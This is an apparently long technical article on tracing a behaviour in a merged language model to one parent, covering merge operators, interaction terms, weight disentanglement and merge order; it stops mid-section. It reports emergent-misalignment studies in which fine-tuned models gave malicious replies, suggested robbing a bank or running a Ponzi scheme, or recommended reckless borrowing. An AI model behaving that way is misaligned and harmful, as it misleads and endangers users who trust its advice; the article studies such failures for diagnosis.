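# Tracing a behaviour in a merged language model to one of its parents: what the weights can and cannot show

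## Merged models and the question of which parent is responsible

A merged language model combines the weights of several existing models, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how a model predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, using many examples, whereas merging computes new ones from the old ones by arithmetic.

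The models combined in a merge, called its parents, are nearly always fine-tuned from the same base model. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, such as medical questions or programming, and it usually changes the weights only a little. Some authors use "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining on raw text, but here it can also be a chat model that already follows instructions. A parent's task vector is the difference between its weights and the base model's, calculated number by number, and it contains every change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

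Many parents exist only as LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of extra weights, which people store and share as a separate file. "Low-rank" means that the update to each large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the file small. Multiplying these thin matrices together gives a task vector like any other.

Merging by weight arithmetic works because the parent models share an ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models with the same starting point tend to stay in one region of low error, so a model with weights between those of two such models usually works too. Networks trained from separate random starts have their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts.

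People merge models because it takes little computing power and no training data. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, notes that a hobbyist can do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and estimates that merged models make up roughly 30 per cent of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face. People also merge models to combine their abilities. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged Japanese-language and mathematical models into a 7-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems in Japanese and beat some earlier Japanese models ten times its size.

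The rule that turns the parents' weights into one set is the merge operator, and the number that multiplies a parent's weights or task vector is its coefficient. The operators that come up most often are these:

- Averaging takes the mean of the parents' weights, weighted or not.
- Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by its coefficient and adds the results to the base model.
- SLERP moves from one parent to another along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the size of the weights does not shrink on the way.
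- TIES discards the small changes in each task vector, picks a direction (up or down) for every weight, and averages only the changes that agree with it.
- DARE deletes a random portion of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate, usually before another operator does the combining.
- Layer stacking, or "frankenmerging", leaves the weights as they are and assembles a new network out of whole layers from different models.

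The formulas, and what they imply about separating one parent's contribution from another's, belong to the section on merge operators.

### Three parents and a piece of bad advice

Suppose a developer merges three parent models tuned from the same base, one on medical questions, one on code and one on role-play. A user asks the merged model what to do with a redundancy payment, and it recommends borrowing against the house and putting everything into options. None of the parents was trained on finance, so which of them is responsible?

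The puzzle can arise in practice because fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on quite different ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or malicious replies to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The original model gave no such replies, and tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by tuning on incorrect advice in many fields, including health. When asked for ways to make money quickly, their version of GPT-4o tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi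 scheme.

The code and medical parents are therefore both plausible sources of the behaviour if their training data was careless. The role-play parent is a plausible source for a different reason. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona", and pushing the original model along it was enough to produce misaligned answers. Training on dialogue for villains and swindlers might have the same effect, though this is a guess based on the mechanism.

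### Lineage, share and behavioural attribution

"Which parent did this come from?" combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is lineage, which is whether a given parent is in the merge at all. The second is share, which is the coefficient it was merged with. The third is behavioural attribution, which is whether the reckless advice would be absent or weaker without that parent.

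Lineage and share are facts about how the model was built, and the weights can carry traces of both. Behavioural attribution is a claim about how the same merge would behave without one parent, and that model may not exist yet. It also needs a measure of the behaviour, such as the proportion of reckless replies to a fixed list of money questions, because a single reckless reply could be due to chance in sampling.

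A lineage test can rule a model out, because a model that never went into the merge cannot have caused anything in it, but confirming that a model is a parent settles very little. In *AttnDiff* (2026), a fingerprinting method that compares models by their attention patterns gave a merged model similarity scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 1.00 with its three parents. That result is useful for checking whether a merge contains a licensed model, but it doesn't help trace the redundancy payment to one parent, since it would implicate the medical, code and role-play parents about equally.

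Knowing a merged model's parents and their coefficients is not enough to tell which parent is responsible for a behaviour. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports two defective adapters among the public ones collected for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. One had a task vector of total size 0.02, compared with about 1 to 17 for the sound adapters, so adding it changed the model by no more than rounding noise. The other was labelled for Llama-3.1 but had been trained on the earlier Llama-3. A plain sum of task vectors, which gives each one the same coefficient, lost 21.7 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, when the defective adapters were included, and 9.2 points with only audited adapters. A controlled comparison attributed essentially all of the difference to the adapter trained on the wrong base. Both defective adapters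 were parents of the merged model and had the same coefficient, yet nearly all of the extra loss came from one of them.

This result can also occur when neither parent is defective. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request is, then merged the two at equal coefficients with four different operators. Refusal of adversarial prompts fell only slightly, from 88 per cent in the parent to between 81 and 85 per cent, while grading accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 12.9 per cent at best. The refusal parent's task vector was four to five times as large as the grading parent's in every layer, and using a coefficient of 0.5 for each does not correct that imbalance. Size probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because grading still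 failed under three of the four operators when they retrained the refusal parent on far less data, which cut its large weight changes about fortyfold.

Testing each parent alone is a useful next step, but it doesn't establish which one is responsible for the merged model's behaviour. A medical parent may give reckless financial advice when run alone, but merging it with the other two parents may dilute that behaviour until it disappears.

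### Five possible answers

The simplest answer is that one parent is the cause. The wrong-base adapter is close to a pure case of this. For emergent misalignment, there is some reason to doubt this answer. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, mixed an adapter tuned on bad medical advice with a harmless one, after scaling the two task vectors to the same size. At an equal mix, about 1 per cent of the broad misalignment remained. If this result carries over to three parents with task vectors of similar size and equal coefficients, a bad medical parent alone probably wouldn't make the merge reckless about money, and a plainly reckless merge would suggest an unusually large task vector or a second source.

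Several parents may each be sufficient to produce a behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà also merged the bad-medical adapter with one tuned on risky financial advice. The two adapters had learned different subjects but had the same broad misalignment, and the merge kept 83 to 96 per cent of it at every mixing proportion tried. If either adapter is removed and the other is run at full strength, the behaviour remains. An investigator who removes parents one at a time will therefore see no change either time and may clear both. But if a harmless adapter replaces the removed one at the same coefficient, the misalignment almost disappears. Whether a parent "made the difference" therefore depends partly on what replaces it, a problem that the section on removal tests must address.

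The cause may also be a combination that no parent supplies alone. In Crisostomi's benign example, merging a parent that can code with one that speaks Japanese gives a model that codes in Japanese. In the running example, the role-play parent might contribute a swaggering character and the code parent a habit of giving direct instructions without caveats, with neither being reckless by itself. Interaction is the part of a merged model's behaviour that is not the sum of the parents' separate effects. Interference is narrower, and means a change in what one parent contributes because another is present. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the accuracy lost in merging is concentrated in pairs of parents that confidently disagreed on the same questions beforehand, so the loss depends on the pairing. Merging does not always match the results of training on both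 tasks together, however. Zhou and Rodolà found that an adapter trained on two tasks together could extract a secret word from another model's internal activity with 23.7 per cent accuracy, while no merge of the two single-task adapters exceeded 12.6 per cent.

The base model can also be responsible, in two ways. It may already give reckless advice, which anyone can check by prompting it. Or merging may dilute caution that a parent had learned. If three parents are averaged and only one learned to be careful about money, the merged model receives a third of that change. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this dilution by merging instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained bases. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base's share grew, then levelled off around the base's own score. The unwanted behaviour came from the base and emerged as the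 tuned parent's influence shrank, so removing that parent would have made it worse.

Last, the merging procedure itself may cause the behaviour. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged general instruction-following models with models adapted to a particular language. With one operator, Breadcrumbs, the merges for Galician and Catalan collapsed completely on machine translation, and models merged by task arithmetic broke down once the coefficient rose to around 1.5. Merging can also change behaviour when there is no second parent. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned models in two forms, one with the LoRA adapter kept separate and one with the same adapter folded into base weights stored at 16-bit precision. Under a criterion set in advance, the folded version passed if it gave the same answer on at least 99 per cent of 3,406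 prompts and moved none of three headline rates by more than two points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. Most of the shifts were small, and rounding probably caused them, at least for the training method whose updates were small and spread out.

What a person should do next differs a good deal from one answer to another:

| Cause | Repairing the model | Assigning blame | Withdrawing one parent |
|---|---|---|---|
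| One parent | Rebuild without it, or with a smaller coefficient | Points to that parent's training | Works, if it is the right one |
| Several parents, each sufficient | Remove or retrain every one of them | Each maker can truthfully reply that the behaviour occurs without their model | Changes little |
| A combination of parents | Break up the combination | No maker could have found it by testing their own model; whoever merged them could | Works for any parent the combination needs, so success does not single one out |
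| The base model | Change the base, or strengthen a parent that restrains it | Points to the base's developer, or to whoever diluted the restraint | Useless, and harmful if that parent was the restraint |
| The merging procedure | Change the operator, coefficients or numerical precision | Points to whoever ran the merge | May help by accident and cast suspicion on a sound parent |

Even in a clear case, the parent whose removal repairs a merge may not be to blame for the problem. Removing the wrong-base adapter fixes the merge that Aharon and colleagues studied, but that adapter might work perfectly well on Llama-3. The fault lies with the incorrect label and with anyone who relied on it without checking before merging.

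### What the investigator has to work with

How far an investigator can trace a behaviour depends on which models they have. With only the merged weights, they can measure the behaviour and compare the weights with a library of well-known models to identify the family. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for that comparison. The tool identified the right family for AlphaMonarch-7B, which was produced by a chain of merges, but could not detect the merging because every ancestor came from the same base. Without the parents, an investigator cannot remove one from the merge to see whether the behaviour changes, so attributing the behaviour to a particular parent would be a guess.

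An investigator who has the merged weights and a list of candidate parents can estimate the merge coefficients and build approximate versions of the merge that each leave out one candidate. Both results depend on which models are on the list. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out AlphaMonarch's immediate parent, the fit gave a grandparent a coefficient of 0.44, which reflected the model's ancestry rather than a merge anyone had performed. An investigator who forgot the role-play model would similarly risk spreading its share over the medical and code models.

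An investigator is in the best position with the full merge recipe: the parents, the base model, the operator, the coefficients, the order of the steps and the random seed, which matters because DARE deletes at random. Some authors publish the full recipe, but many publish much less. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face named no parent. The full recipe is enough to establish lineage and share. It does not establish which parent the reckless advice came from, but the investigator can use it to rebuild the merge, check that the copy still tells people to borrow against the house, and then build it again without the medical parent.

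## How merge operators combine parents, and when a contribution can be separated

Whether a merged model contains a distinct contribution from each parent depends first on the merge operator. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights, $\tau_i$ the task vector of parent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ that parent's coefficient. *Task Alignment* (2026) gives a general formula that covers many operators:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi(\tau_i)$$

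Here $\phi$ stands for whatever the operator does to a task vector before adding it, such as deleting its small values. The formula has one term per parent, but $\phi$ may depend on all the task vectors at once. A useful test of separability therefore requires each parent's term to depend on that parent alone, so that removing a parent deletes its term and leaves the others unchanged.

### Averaging, task arithmetic and DARE

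Weighted averaging multiplies each parent's full weights by a coefficient, with the coefficients adding up to one. Each parent's weights are $\theta_0 + \tau_i$, so the base model comes out whole and the rest is a sum of task vectors:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_0 + \tau_i) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\tau_i \qquad \text{when} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Task arithmetic uses the right-hand side directly and drops the requirement that the coefficients add up to one. A common default is 0.4 for each parent, so three parents' coefficients add up to 1.2. Both operators pass the test, but with averaging there are two ways to remove a parent. Suppose three parents have a coefficient of one third each and the developer drops the medical one. The other two can stay at a third, with the base model making up the missing third, or they can rise to a half, which makes their own terms larger.

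Averages that compute their coefficients from the parents themselves fail the test. Fisher-weighted averaging, which Song and Zheng describe, gives each weight in a parent its own coefficient, based on how sensitive that parent's predictions are to the weight, divided by the total sensitivity across all parents. Dropping one parent changes that total and so changes every other parent's share.

DARE deletes each update (each single number in a task vector) with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

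$$\hat\tau_i = \frac{(1-m_i)\odot\tau_i}{1-p}, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

The mask $m_i$ is a random string of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. At $p = 0.9$, an update of 0.001 becomes 0 nine times in ten and 0.01 otherwise, so its average over many draws is still 0.001. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proved that this keeps the average output of a linear layer the same. It also found that models could lose 90 per cent of their updates with little effect on performance, and that a 70-billion-parameter model could lose 99 per cent. DARE depends on updates being small, usually within 0.002 after ordinary fine-tuning. After continued pretraining, updates can reach about 0.03, and DARE stops working.

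DARE followed by task arithmetic gives $\theta_0 + \alpha\sum_i\hat\tau_i$, which passes the test as long as removing one parent doesn't change the masks of the others. But each term is a random sample of its parent's updates. At a drop rate of $p = 0.9$, a second run with a different seed would keep only about a tenth of the updates that the first run kept.

### SLERP

For two models, A and B, the SLERP formula is:

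$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B), and $\Omega$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. SLERP's result is a sum of two terms, but the angle depends on both parents, so swapping B for another model also changes the coefficient of A, and A's contribution is not strictly separable from B's.

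How much spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) differs from averaging depends on what the software applies it to. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the angle between two full models from the same base is usually small, and SLERP is almost the same as averaging. At an angle of 5 degrees, the halfway coefficients are 0.5005 each instead of 0.5. A test in *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used merging library, is consistent with this. When Meditron-7B, a medical model, was merged with the chat version of Llama 2, the SLERP and linear merges scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

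SLERP differs much more from averaging when it is applied to task vectors, because two task vectors can be close to perpendicular. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* that the average of two perpendicular updates of length $r$ has length only $r/\sqrt{2}$. SLERP restores the full length by giving each update a coefficient of about 0.71. The formula takes only two models, so merging three requires two steps, and the result can depend on the order in which the models are merged.

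### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed TIES to stop the parents' updates from cancelling or diluting each other. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest updates by absolute size and set the rest to zero. Across eleven tasks, keeping the top 20 per cent worked about as well as keeping everything.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving updates from all parents. The sign of the total wins.
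3. Average the agreeing values: take the mean of the updates that have the winning sign, ignore the others, multiply by a coefficient and add the result to the base model.

Trimming handles each parent separately, but the election depends on all of them together. Suppose that, for one weight, the medical parent's update is +3 and the code and role-play parents' updates are −2 each, in some small unit. All three survive trimming, and the coefficient is 1. The updates sum to −1, so the negative sign wins and the merged update is the mean of the two negative updates, −2. Without the role-play parent, the sum is +1, so the positive sign wins and the merged update is +3.

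| Parents in the merge | Task arithmetic, coefficient 1 | Plain average of those present | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, code, role-play | −1 | −0.33 | −2 |
| Code, role-play | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Medical, code | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |

Under task arithmetic, removing a parent always shifts the merged weight by exactly that parent's update. Under TIES, removing the medical parent leaves the weight unchanged, because that parent contributed nothing to the original merge. Removing the role-play parent, whose update was −2, shifts the weight by 5, because the medical parent alone then sets it.

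After the merge, anyone with the recipe can still write the TIES result as a sum of 0 from the medical parent, −1 from code and −1 from role-play. That sum is correct for that one merge, but it has to be recomputed for every other set of parents, so it can't predict what removing a parent will do. How often this matters depends on how often signs conflict. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between two models, and more as the number of models grew.

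Running DARE before TIES makes the sign election depend partly on chance. With the same three updates and $p = 0.5$, DARE either drops or doubles each update, which gives eight equally likely cases. If trimming removes nothing further, the merged update is −4 in four of them, +6 in three and 0 in one. The same parents and coefficients can therefore move a weight in opposite directions, depending only on the random seed.

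### Layer stacking

MergeKit calls layer stacking "passthrough", and Goddard and colleagues name Goliath-120b as a popular model built this way. If $h_l$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, a four-layer stack from parents A and B might be:

$$f(x) = h_4^{B}(h_3^{A}(h_2^{B}(h_1^{A}(x))))$$

When a merge stacks layers from different parents, every weight comes from exactly one parent, so the origin of the weights is clearer than under any other operator, even though the result is not a sum of terms. The behaviour is harder to divide between the parents. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so a layer from one parent receives inputs that it never received during that parent's training. An investigator also cannot remove a parent just by deleting its layers, because something has to replace them, and the choice of replacement will affect the result.

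### Many sets of parents give the same merge

Separate terms are of little use to someone who has only the merged weights. If two parents have equal coefficients and one of their weights averages to 4, the parents may have had 6 and 2, or 5 and 3, or 104 and −96. More generally, for two parents and any vector $r$:

$$\alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2 = \alpha_1\left(\tau_1 - \frac{r}{\alpha_1}\right) + \alpha_2\left(\tau_2 + \frac{r}{\alpha_2}\right)$$

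Different sets of parents can produce the same merge, because a change to one parent's weights can offset a change to another's. A merge of three 7-billion-parameter models has 7 billion parameters, while its parents have 21 billion in total, so 14 billion remain undetermined even for someone who knows the base model, the operator and the coefficients. If the coefficients are unknown, they are undetermined too, since doubling a task vector and halving its coefficient leaves the merge unchanged.

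We can rule out most of these alternatives, such as 104 and −96, because nobody would train such models. But the alternatives that matter most for blame remain plausible. If a weight change $r$ makes a model reckless with money, moving it from the medical parent to the code parent, rescaled as in the formula, leaves every weight of the merged model unchanged. No test of the merged model alone could distinguish the two histories, and both are believable because careless training data in either field can produce broad misalignment.

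TIES loses even more information. In the example above, the medical parent's update could have been anything between 0 and +4 without changing the merged weight, because TIES elected the negative sign and discarded the positive update. DARE erases the updates it drops. Layer stacking preserves the layers it copies, so a true parent will match them exactly, but it keeps nothing from the layers it discards. Narrowing down the parents therefore requires outside information, usually a list of candidate models whose coefficients can be fitted to the merge.

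### Why separate weights do not give separate behaviour

Even if the investigator has all the information about the merge, and the operator was plain task arithmetic, the merged model's behaviour may not be a simple sum of contributions in the way its weights are.

Within a single linear layer, the parents' contributions add. If the base layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and two parents add the matrices $A$ and $B$ to $W$, the merged layer's output is $Wx + Ax + Bx$. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measures interference in such a layer by subtracting one parent's task vector from the merged task vector and applying the difference to that parent's inputs. The effect of an update still depends on the input, so $B$ does not change the output when $Bx$ is zero.

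However, a language model has dozens of layers, and changes to different layers multiply instead of simply adding. Suppose a toy network outputs $w_2w_1x$, where the input $x$ is 1 and both weights are 1 in the base model. The code parent raises $w_1$ by 0.1, and the role-play parent raises $w_2$ by 0.2, so their outputs are 1.1 and 1.2. If the two effects simply added, the merged model would output 1.3. With both changes, it outputs $1.1 \times 1.2 = 1.32$. The extra 0.02 comes from the two changes acting together, even though the parents changed different weights.

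The same thing appears in a full-sized model as the cross terms of a Taylor expansion. Let $f$ be any smooth measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model recommends options to the user with the redundancy payment. To second order in the task vectors:

$$f(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \approx f(\theta_0) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, g^\top\tau_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i^2\,\tau_i^\top H\tau_i + \sum_{i<j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\tau_i^\top H\tau_j$$

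The gradient $g$ lists how strongly $f$ responds to a small change in each weight. The Hessian $H$ describes how the response to one weight changes when another weight changes. Each term in the first two sums involves only one parent, so an investigator could credit it to that parent. Each term in the last sum involves two parents and vanishes if either is absent. With three parents there are three such terms, one each for medical and code, medical and role-play, and code and role-play. The Shapley value from game theory splits each of these cross terms equally between its two parents, but that is a convention for sharing credit, not a finding about the model.

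*DisTaC* (2025) expands the training loss for a merge of two task vectors and notes that the cross term can be positive or negative, so one parent may strengthen or weaken the other. Crisostomi finds that merging differs from training on all the tasks together by a related second-order curvature term.

Measuring the interaction between two parents takes no calculus. Ji and colleagues define it, for a loss $L$ and weighted task vectors $u$ and $v$, as:

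$$I(u,v) = L(\theta_0+u+v) - L(\theta_0+u) - L(\theta_0+v) + L(\theta_0)$$

This is exact, but it requires running four models: the base, the base with each parent's update alone, and the base with both updates. The size of the interaction $I$ is at most $K\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert$, where $K$ is a bound on the curvature in the region between the four models. Halving both coefficients cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the first-order effects, which is why merges close to the base model tend to be closer to additive. The interaction can be nonzero even when the task vectors are perpendicular, as in the toy network.

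*MAP* (2024) applies the second-order form by modelling each benchmark score as a quadratic function of the coefficients and fitting that function to a sample of merges, for instance 20 merges of two parents. The off-diagonal entries of the fitted matrix are the cross terms. Three parents require estimating only ten numbers, three of them cross terms, so someone who can rebuild the merge at various coefficients could fit the rate of reckless replies in the same way. The method works only where a quadratic approximates the behaviour well, and it would fail for a behaviour that switches on abruptly at some coefficient.

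Whether parents interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the base model's log-odds of a reckless reply are −4, and two parents each add 2 independently. The reckless rate is 1.8 per cent for the base model, 11.9 per cent with either parent and 50 per cent with both. Adding the two separate increases to the base rate predicts 22 per cent. More than half of the final rate therefore seems to come from the parents' combination when measured in percentages, even though they don't interact on the log-odds scale. Anyone claiming that two parents "combined" to produce a behaviour needs to state which scale they used.

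A merge can also fail without any interaction between its parents, so failure alone is not evidence of interaction. In a counterexample by Ji and colleagues, each parent raises the score on its own task by one point and lowers the score on the other's task by two. Adding the parents' changes leaves both tasks one point below the base model. Because the effects are additive, the loss on each task is easy to attribute to the other task's parent.

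### Weight disentanglement

The condition under which parents act separately has a name, weight disentanglement, from Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Each task $t$ has its own set of inputs $D_t$, and these sets do not overlap. A model is disentangled if its output is a sum of functions, one per task, each of which is zero outside that task's inputs, plus a function for everything else. This is equivalent to:

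$$f\left(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\right) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets}\end{cases}$$

Under this condition, the merged model behaves on a medical question as if the medical parent were the only one in it. On a question that belongs to no parent's task, it behaves like the base model. The condition does not require the model to be linear or its answers to be good. In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) restate it for language models and for any merge operator, including TIES, with each parent at full strength on its own inputs. They prove that the divergence between the merged model and each parent on that parent's own inputs can fall to zero for all parents only if the condition holds.

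None of the three parents was trained on finance, so a perfectly disentangled merge would answer the question about the redundancy payment as the base model does. If the base model gives sensible financial advice, reckless advice from the merged model proves that disentanglement has failed somewhere. Emergent misalignment is a failure of this kind, because one task vector changes the answers to questions far from its training data.

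Attribution requires a weaker condition, additivity, which means that the effect of the whole merge is the sum of the effects that each parent has alone. The parents' effects may still extend to other subjects. If additivity holds, an investigator could add each parent to the base model separately, at its coefficient in the merge, and measure its share of the recklessness.

### How far real models meet the condition

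Most of the direct evidence on disentanglement comes from image classifiers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and measured how often the merged model's prediction differed from that of the relevant parent alone, at the same coefficient. The predictions rarely differed in a region around the base model, but they differed more often once both coefficients exceeded 1. Larger models were more disentangled. With task vectors for eight tasks added, the smallest CLIP model tested kept 76.5 per cent of the single-task accuracy on average, and the largest kept 88.8 per cent.

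They also fine-tuned linearised versions of the models, whose output is by construction a first-order function of the weights, so every cross term is zero. The smallest model then kept 85.4 per cent, which recovered a good part of the loss. The remaining loss cannot come from interaction, and probably comes from the parents changing the outputs on one another's inputs, as in the counterexample above, and from the single coefficient that all eight had to share.

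Separation seems to require pretraining. The smallest model, fine-tuned from random weights, reached 48.5 per cent on single tasks, but adding the resulting task vectors gave 5.5 per cent, about the same as with no training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still lists the reason for pretraining's effect as an open question. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one property of a model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes its weight vectors perpendicular, and it improves merges by encouraging perpendicular weight vectors. Because the property is only shown to be sufficient, the proof does not explain how ordinary pretrained models become partly disentangled.

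For language models, the closest measurement is of additivity. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, trained LoRA adapters for several tasks on Qwen2.5 models, merged them in pairs at many coefficients, and predicted the merged model's scores for the next token (roughly, the next word) by adding up the changes that each adapter made alone. Their interaction ratio divides the gap between this prediction and the real merged model by the distance that the merge moved from the base model. On programming prompts, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and all task vectors scaled to the same length, the ratio was:

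- 0.4 per cent for a code adapter and a random direction
- 2.5 per cent for code and maths
- 8.5 per cent for code and safety
- 9.3 per cent for two code adapters trained with different seeds

These figures make the merges look more additive than they are. The numerator and denominator of the ratio are both divergences, which grow roughly with the square of a small change, so a ratio of 8.5 per cent corresponds to a gap about 0.3 times as large as the whole movement from the base. That is a sizeable error when dividing responsibility between two parents. The high figure for two code adapters also suggests that merges are less additive when the parents were trained on similar material, although part of it may come from moving twice as far in one direction.

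The ratio depends heavily on what the user asks. For safety and translation adapters, it was 3.8 per cent on maths prompts and 38.7 per cent on requests for summaries. No single number describes how separable a merge is, and a good result on maths questions would not carry over to questions about redundancy payments. Merges of larger models aren't clearly easier to separate. On programming prompts, the gap between the code-and-safety ratio and the code-and-maths ratio grew from 6.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.5 at 7 billion, whereas larger CLIP models were more disentangled. The two studies used different measures and kinds of model, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they give no reason to assume that large language models are safely additive.

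The gap between the two pairs also depends on the prompt format. On one set of 60 public programming prompts, Zhu and colleagues measured a gap of 6.9 points with plain text, 0.3 with the instruction template used for fine-tuning, and 12.5 with a chat template that the adapters had not been trained on. According to a companion study they cite, the gap probably shrinks in the fine-tuning template because each adapter's own effect becomes many times larger, which lowers the ratio even though the interaction is still there. An investigator who tests only in the fine-tuning format could wrongly conclude that the parents act separately.

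These ratios are all for the first token of a reply and for merges by simple addition. When Zhu and colleagues merged the same adapters with TIES, the model moved only 40 to 70 per cent as far from the base as it did under addition, and the additive prediction was too high in every case. The gap between prediction and result reflects both real interaction and the effects of trimming and sign election. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a better baseline for operators like TIES to future work.

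## Merge order and load order

The formulas for merge operators combine all the parents in a single step. Many real merges take several steps, because the operator accepts only two models or a developer adds a new parent to an existing merge. The result may then depend on merge order, the sequence in which the developer combines the parents. Load order, the sequence in which software lists or loads the models, usually has no effect, but it can accidentally change a recipe.

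### When order changes the merged model

In task arithmetic, the merged model $\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2+\alpha_3\tau_3$ is the same whichever task vector comes first, as long as each keeps its own coefficient. This holds even when a developer adds one parent at a time, because each step only adds $\alpha_i\tau_i$ to the total so far. Computers round after each addition, so two orders may give weights that differ in the last digit.

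A chain of pairwise averages behaves differently. Suppose a developer averages A with B, then averages the result with C:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\,C=\frac{1}{4}A+\frac{1}{4}B+\frac{1}{2}C$$

Both steps used equal weights, yet C has twice the share of A or B. Moving A to the end raises its share from a quarter to a half, while swapping A and B at the start changes nothing. The operation is therefore commutative (either model can come first in a pair) but not associative (the result depends on which pair is merged first), so the six possible orders of three parents produce three different models.

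The imbalance grows quickly with the number of parents. In a chain of eight, the last parent has a share of 1/2 and the first two have 1/128 each. A developer can avoid this by merging in the second parent with a weight of 1/2, the third with 1/3, the fourth with 1/4 and so on. The result is a running mean, so all parents have equal shares regardless of order.

In the running example, suppose that only the medical parent learned to be reckless, and that the merged model recommends options to the user with the redundancy payment only if that parent's share exceeds 0.4. The medical parent's share is 0.5 if it is merged last, so the bad advice appears, but only 0.25 if the code or role-play parent is merged last, so the advice is sound. An investigator who saw only the second kind of chain would clear the medical parent, even though both kinds used the same parents, operator and weights at each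 step. A steep dependence on share is realistic. In Zhou and Rodolà's equal mix of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one, the misalignment almost vanished, so the threshold for that pair would be above 0.5.

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) points out that SLERP and TIES are not associative either. When SLERP is applied to full weights, the parents' shares are nearly the same as with averaging. When it merges three perpendicular task vectors of equal length in two halfway steps, the first two parents each have a coefficient of 0.5 and the last has 0.71. Moving a parent to the end therefore raises its coefficient by about 41 per cent, whereas averaging would double it.

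With TIES, order can reverse the direction in which a weight moves. Suppose that the medical parent's update to one weight is +4, the code parent's is −3 and the role-play parent's is +1, that trimming removes nothing and that the coefficient is 1:

| Sequence of TIES merges | Final update |
|---|---|
| All three at once | +2.5 |
| Medical and code, then role-play | +2.5 |
| Medical and role-play, then code | −3 |
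| Code and role-play, then medical | +4 |

Averaging the medical and role-play updates first reduces the positive side to +2.5, so the code parent's −3 then determines the sign. A chain of merges can also give a different result from a one-step merge even when the order of the chain makes no difference. With the updates from the earlier TIES example (+3, −2 and −2), the one-step merge gives −2, but every chain gives +3 because the two negative updates are never added together against the +3.

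"Merging order" can also mean the order in which layers are merged. *Navigating the Accuracy-Size Trade-Off with Flexible Model Merging* (Dhasade, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2025) compares merging the early layers first with merging the late layers first. Its method combines each group of layers from the original task vectors, so it doesn't merge parents one after another. Starting from the last layers worked worst on an image model, but this doesn't show which parent should come first.

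### Where order enters in software

Two common tools are mergekit, which merges whole models, and PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training and combining adapters. According to the README of Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a merge begins with a configuration file that lists the models and, for some operators, names one as the base. Linear merging ignores the base setting, while task arithmetic, TIES and DARE require it. Because the user names the base explicitly, reordering the list does not change which model is the base.

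Naming the wrong base does change the merge. If the user runs task arithmetic with parent A in the base slot, the software subtracts A's weights from the others instead of the common ancestor's:

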